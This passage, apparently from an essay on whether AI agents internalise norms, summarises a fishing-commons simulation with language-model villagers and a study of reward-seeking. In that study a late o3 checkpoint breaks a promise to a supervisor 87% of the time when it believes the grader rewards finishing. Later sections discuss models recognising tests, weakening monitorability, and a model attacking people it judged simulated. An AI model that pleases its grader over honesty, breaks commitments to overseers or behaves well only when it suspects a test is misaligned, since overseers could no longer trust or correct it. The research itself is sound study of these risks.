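S is the number of fish left, K is the most fish the lake can hold (300), and r is the growth rate, which is 0.2 in the "harsh" environment and 0.6 in the "rich" one. The stock grows fastest when 150 fish are left, at which point the harsh lake gains 15 fish and the rich one gains 45.

The villagers can also punish one another. At the end of each round, everyone proposes a community policy in a sentence or two and votes on the proposals, and the winning policy applies in the next round. Each villager's prompt contains this policy and, on a separate line, a "personal strategy" that the villager can rewrite after seeing how others have done. A villager's personal strategy can therefore contradict the community policy.

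Gupta and colleagues first tested the set-up with simple rule-based agents, running each condition 100 times. These agents hold numbers instead of sentences. The community's norm is the median of the catch limits they propose, and an agent breaks it by catching more. They learn by copying others who have done better, with this probability:

Pr(*i* copies *k*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−δ(P*ₖ* − P*ᵢ*)))

P*ₖ* and P*ᵢ* are the two agents' recent payoffs, and δ sets how strongly the difference in payoffs affects whether *i* copies *k*. If the payoffs are equal, *i* copies *k* half the time. The language-model villagers have no such formula. They read about other villagers' efforts and payoffs, draw their own conclusions, and judge for themselves whether someone has broken the policy.

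The language-model experiments compared seven models, with ten runs per condition and a limit of 50 rounds. Villagers began with either an altruistic strategy, such as preserving the lake for future generations, or a selfish one, such as taking as much as possible before others do. A run ended when the fish ran out or the first villager starved. The results were partly similar to those of the rule-based agents:

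| Environment | Rule-based agents | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh | Altruistic groups last longest | Altruistic groups last longer with the larger models; groups with smaller models collapse early whatever their attitude |
| Rich | Mixed groups do best | DeepSeek-R1 often reaches round 50; Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o stop at around 30 whatever their attitude; smaller models often last longer if they start out selfish |

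Mixed groups of rule-based agents do well in the rich environment because they start with more varied strategies, so they have more good ones to copy. Gupta and colleagues think the language-model villagers benefited less from variety because they don't copy strategies directly and tend to stick to the norm they started with.

In the rich environment, the choice of model explained 28% of the variation in survival, while the mix of altruistic and selfish villagers explained only 2%. So a model's training mattered far more than the attitude in its first prompt. But some models may just have been better at working out how many fish to leave, so this doesn't show that they had different norms. In one example, villagers running on DeepSeek-R1 agreed by round 10 to cut their effort from 1.0 to 0.6, while those running on GPT-4o took until round 30 to do the same.

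Gupta and colleagues also removed parts of the design for three of the models. Groups that could neither vote on a policy nor see how others were doing lasted 16.2 rounds on average. Groups that could only learn from others lasted 17.6, and those that could only vote lasted 27.1. Having a shared norm in the prompt clearly helped, at least with some models. But this is evidence about norms in instructions, since nobody removed the policy after thirty rounds to see whether the agents would still follow it.

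### Who supplies the stakes

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) raises the more general objection that the experimenter usually decides what the agents in such experiments care about. In one example, 24 agents meet in random pairs and each picks one of ten names. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't, and the prompt tells each agent to maximise its points. The population settles on one name. Formal models had predicted for decades that such payoffs produce conventions, so the result shows that language models can sustain a norm when somebody gives them a goal it serves, but not which norms they would form from goals of their own.

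Agents outside the laboratory rarely have a score to maximise. Anagnou and Salge imagine an agent that buys supplies for a firm. It is told to "get a good deal", but it also tries to help the supplier's agent. Its training largely determines how it balances the two, and nobody can predict from a table of payoffs what norms many such agents would develop.

The objection applies only partly to the lake experiment. Gupta and colleagues deliberately gave the villagers no payoff table and no goal of maximising anything, but the prompt says that a villager whose balance becomes negative will die. Anagnou and Salge put descriptions of this kind between the two extremes, because the experimenter supplies the danger but the tendency to avoid it comes from the model. They suggest that the model has this tendency because death has bad associations in the text it learned from.

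The term "emulated stake" describes a model's tendency to act as if something mattered to it because it learned from people who did care about that thing. For instance, models often give up a correct answer when the prompt lists several other participants who all gave the same wrong one. Another experiment used questions with no correct answer, and five of six models conformed more under social pressure, for example when the ballot was named instead of secret or when the vote would count in a performance review. The models weren't told to care about their reputation.

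Anagnou and Salge propose to look for norms in a group's behaviour first and to ask about the mechanism only afterwards. Like Butterfill's norm-like patterns, their norms don't require anyone to have a normative attitude. They use three tests:

1. Does the group's behaviour become more uniform?
2. If the experimenter removes the agents' means of rewarding and punishing one another, does the uniformity disappear?
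3. If the experimenter runs the system many times under similar conditions, does it sometimes settle on a different behaviour?

The third test excludes behaviour that competition forces on everyone. Firms that trade shares by computer all try to be as fast as possible, and no market settles on a slower speed, so being fast isn't a norm. The naming game passes, because different populations choose different words. But a later study found that above a certain population size, which depends on the model and the words, every population that reaches agreement chooses the same word. By this test, the same convention can therefore be a norm in a small group but not in a large one.

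The second test resembles the council abolishing its fine. If the behaviour stops, the agents were maintaining it through their reactions to one another. If it continues but the same community used to maintain it, Anagnou and Salge still count it as a norm and compare it to the norms people have internalised. They call it an "emulated regularity" if only the humans who wrote the training text ever maintained it.

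This distinction is useful for studying what groups of models do to one another, but it seems less relevant to what a single agent has internalised. Dina may go on taking her litter home in a country where nobody has ever expected it. Whether she has internalised the norm depends on whether it guides her now, not on whether her new neighbours ever enforced it. Anagnou and Salge could answer that Dina grew up among people who could praise or scold her, whereas a model has only read about such people. But they accept that training with human feedback is a kind of social maintenance, because people reward the answers they prefer.

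To find out what tendencies models already have, the proposed experiments would compare prompts that leave the model to decide what matters with matching prompts that state a payoff. They would also compare models before and after fine-tuning, to see which stage of training a tendency comes from, and put agents in groups where they can affect one another. They would measure actions rather than words, since an agent may apologise when sanctioned and then carry on, as Carlos did with his first cigarette.

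### Following a norm or pleasing the grader

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores each model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader rewards honesty, a model may become honest, or it may learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. It will behave the same either way as long as the grader rewards honesty.

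Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They then trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. The documents taught one copy that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy was taught the reverse. The documents described only what each party wanted, not how any model had behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

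Each copy then faced a test in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, although it couldn't finish its coding task without it. Three kinds of model should behave differently in this test:

| | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| A model that follows the grader | Often breaks the promise | Rarely breaks it |
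| A model that follows the leadership | Rarely breaks it | Often breaks it |
| A model that keeps promises for their own sake | Rarely breaks it | Rarely breaks it |
| Early version of o3 | Broke it 40% of the time | Broke it 24% of the time |
| Late version of o3 | Broke it 87% of the time | Broke it 9% of the time |

The late version looks very much like a model that follows the grader and is careful about whatever the grader checks. Someone who tested only the copy in the right-hand column would have seen it keep its promise 91% of the time and might have concluded that it had internalised a norm of honesty.

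The design needs two opposed beliefs because a model's response to a single one would be ambiguous. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same work. Suppose a model learns that the grader prefers one way of writing a loop, and it starts to write loops that way. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like such loops too. If it has also learned that users prefer the opposite, the second explanation no longer works.

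Højmark and colleagues used training instead of stating the preferences in the prompt, because a model might disbelieve such a statement or recognise it as a test. They also ran many comparisons on coding style, where neither option is morally better. Later versions of the models sided more with the grader against users, leadership or an invented European law than early versions did. Their choices changed much less when the conflict was between two other parties, so the models weren't simply becoming more responsive to anybody's wishes.

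The researchers checked the method on models that others had trained to cheat on coding tests. One of these models shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

The experiment doesn't show whether a model wants the grader's approval as an end in itself or seeks it to protect some other goal, such as not being modified. Both kinds of model do what the grader rewards as long as one is present, and Højmark and colleagues don't try to tell them apart. They studied one training run, and the o3 that OpenAI released had further training that these versions lacked. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways.

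A small difference between the two copies would also not have proved that a model follows the norm for its own sake. The model might not have recalled the documents during the task, or it might have been following some authority that the documents didn't mention. Reading so much about honesty can also make a model more honest for a while, regardless of who the documents say wants honesty. Højmark and colleagues suspect that this happened with the early version, since both of its copies broke the promise much less often than it had before. The method is therefore better at detecting a model that only tries to please its grader than at identifying one that has internalised a norm.

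### Models that suspect a test

Keeping to the right on an empty street is evidence about a person's motives only if she believes the street is empty. Experimenters can seldom be sure that a language model believes it is unobserved. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that leading models have become better at recognising tests as their general abilities have grown. If a model suspects a test, its good behaviour is weak evidence of how it would behave if it thought nobody was checking. Developers can also monitor a model's actions and written reasoning while people are using it, but according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

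"Evaluation invariance" means that a model behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test, and cheema complains that Anthropic published little about it for its model Mythos 5.2. Anthropic did report that in 43% of its automated audits, the model's internal states linked the suspicion of a test to a concrete choice. But cheema points out that readers can't tell from this whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

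Bad behaviour is easier to interpret than good behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often decided, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. They recommend that evaluators still treat such attacks as important evidence, because a model that too readily believes its victims aren't real may attack real people.

### Stable dispositions and reasons

Suppose a future model keeps its promises in short and long tasks, whatever it believes about graders and developers, and whether or not it suspects a test. Philosophers would still disagree about whether it had internalised the norm of keeping promises.

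One view is that internalisation is just a disposition this stable. Sripada and Stich leave open what form a norm takes in a person's head, and Epstein thinks that internalising a norm means learning not to think about it. It shouldn't matter that the disposition came from training, since people get theirs largely from their upbringing. Stability is also what matters to a firm deciding whether to trust the agent with its accounts. This test is much harder than the one people passed by waiting at a pointless traffic light on a screen.

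The other view is that the agent must also treat the norm as a reason, not just follow it out of reliable habit. Hart would expect an agent that accepts a norm to criticise violations, including its own, and to regard such criticism as fair. Carlos did some of this when he reminded another customer not to smoke. But language models were trained on many such reminders and can easily produce them, and Mythos 5 also gave reasons for its attacks. So the reason an agent gives must also affect what it does.

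The method of Højmark and colleagues could be adapted to test this by changing what a model believes about the norm rather than about the grader. Some copies of a model could learn from documents that a promise to a supervisor lapses once the supervisor leaves the project, and others that it remains binding. Both groups would then promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and the supervisor would leave. A model that merely had a habit of avoiding tools it had promised not to use would avoid the tool whichever documents it had learned from, whereas a model that treated the promise as a reason would use the tool only if it believed the promise had lapsed. To rule out obedience to the grader, the experimenters would also have to vary the grader's preferences and find that this made no difference.

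Conte and Castelfranchi's theory predicts this pattern for a normative goal, which an agent gives up when it stops believing that the norm applies. The pattern would be good evidence that the norm was working as a reason, at least in the sense that the agent's belief about the norm controlled what it did. Some philosophers would want more, such as an ability to feel bound by the promise, and no experiment on behaviour could settle whether an agent has that. The late version of o3 hadn't internalised a norm of keeping promises on either view, because its honesty depended so heavily on what it thought the grader rewarded.
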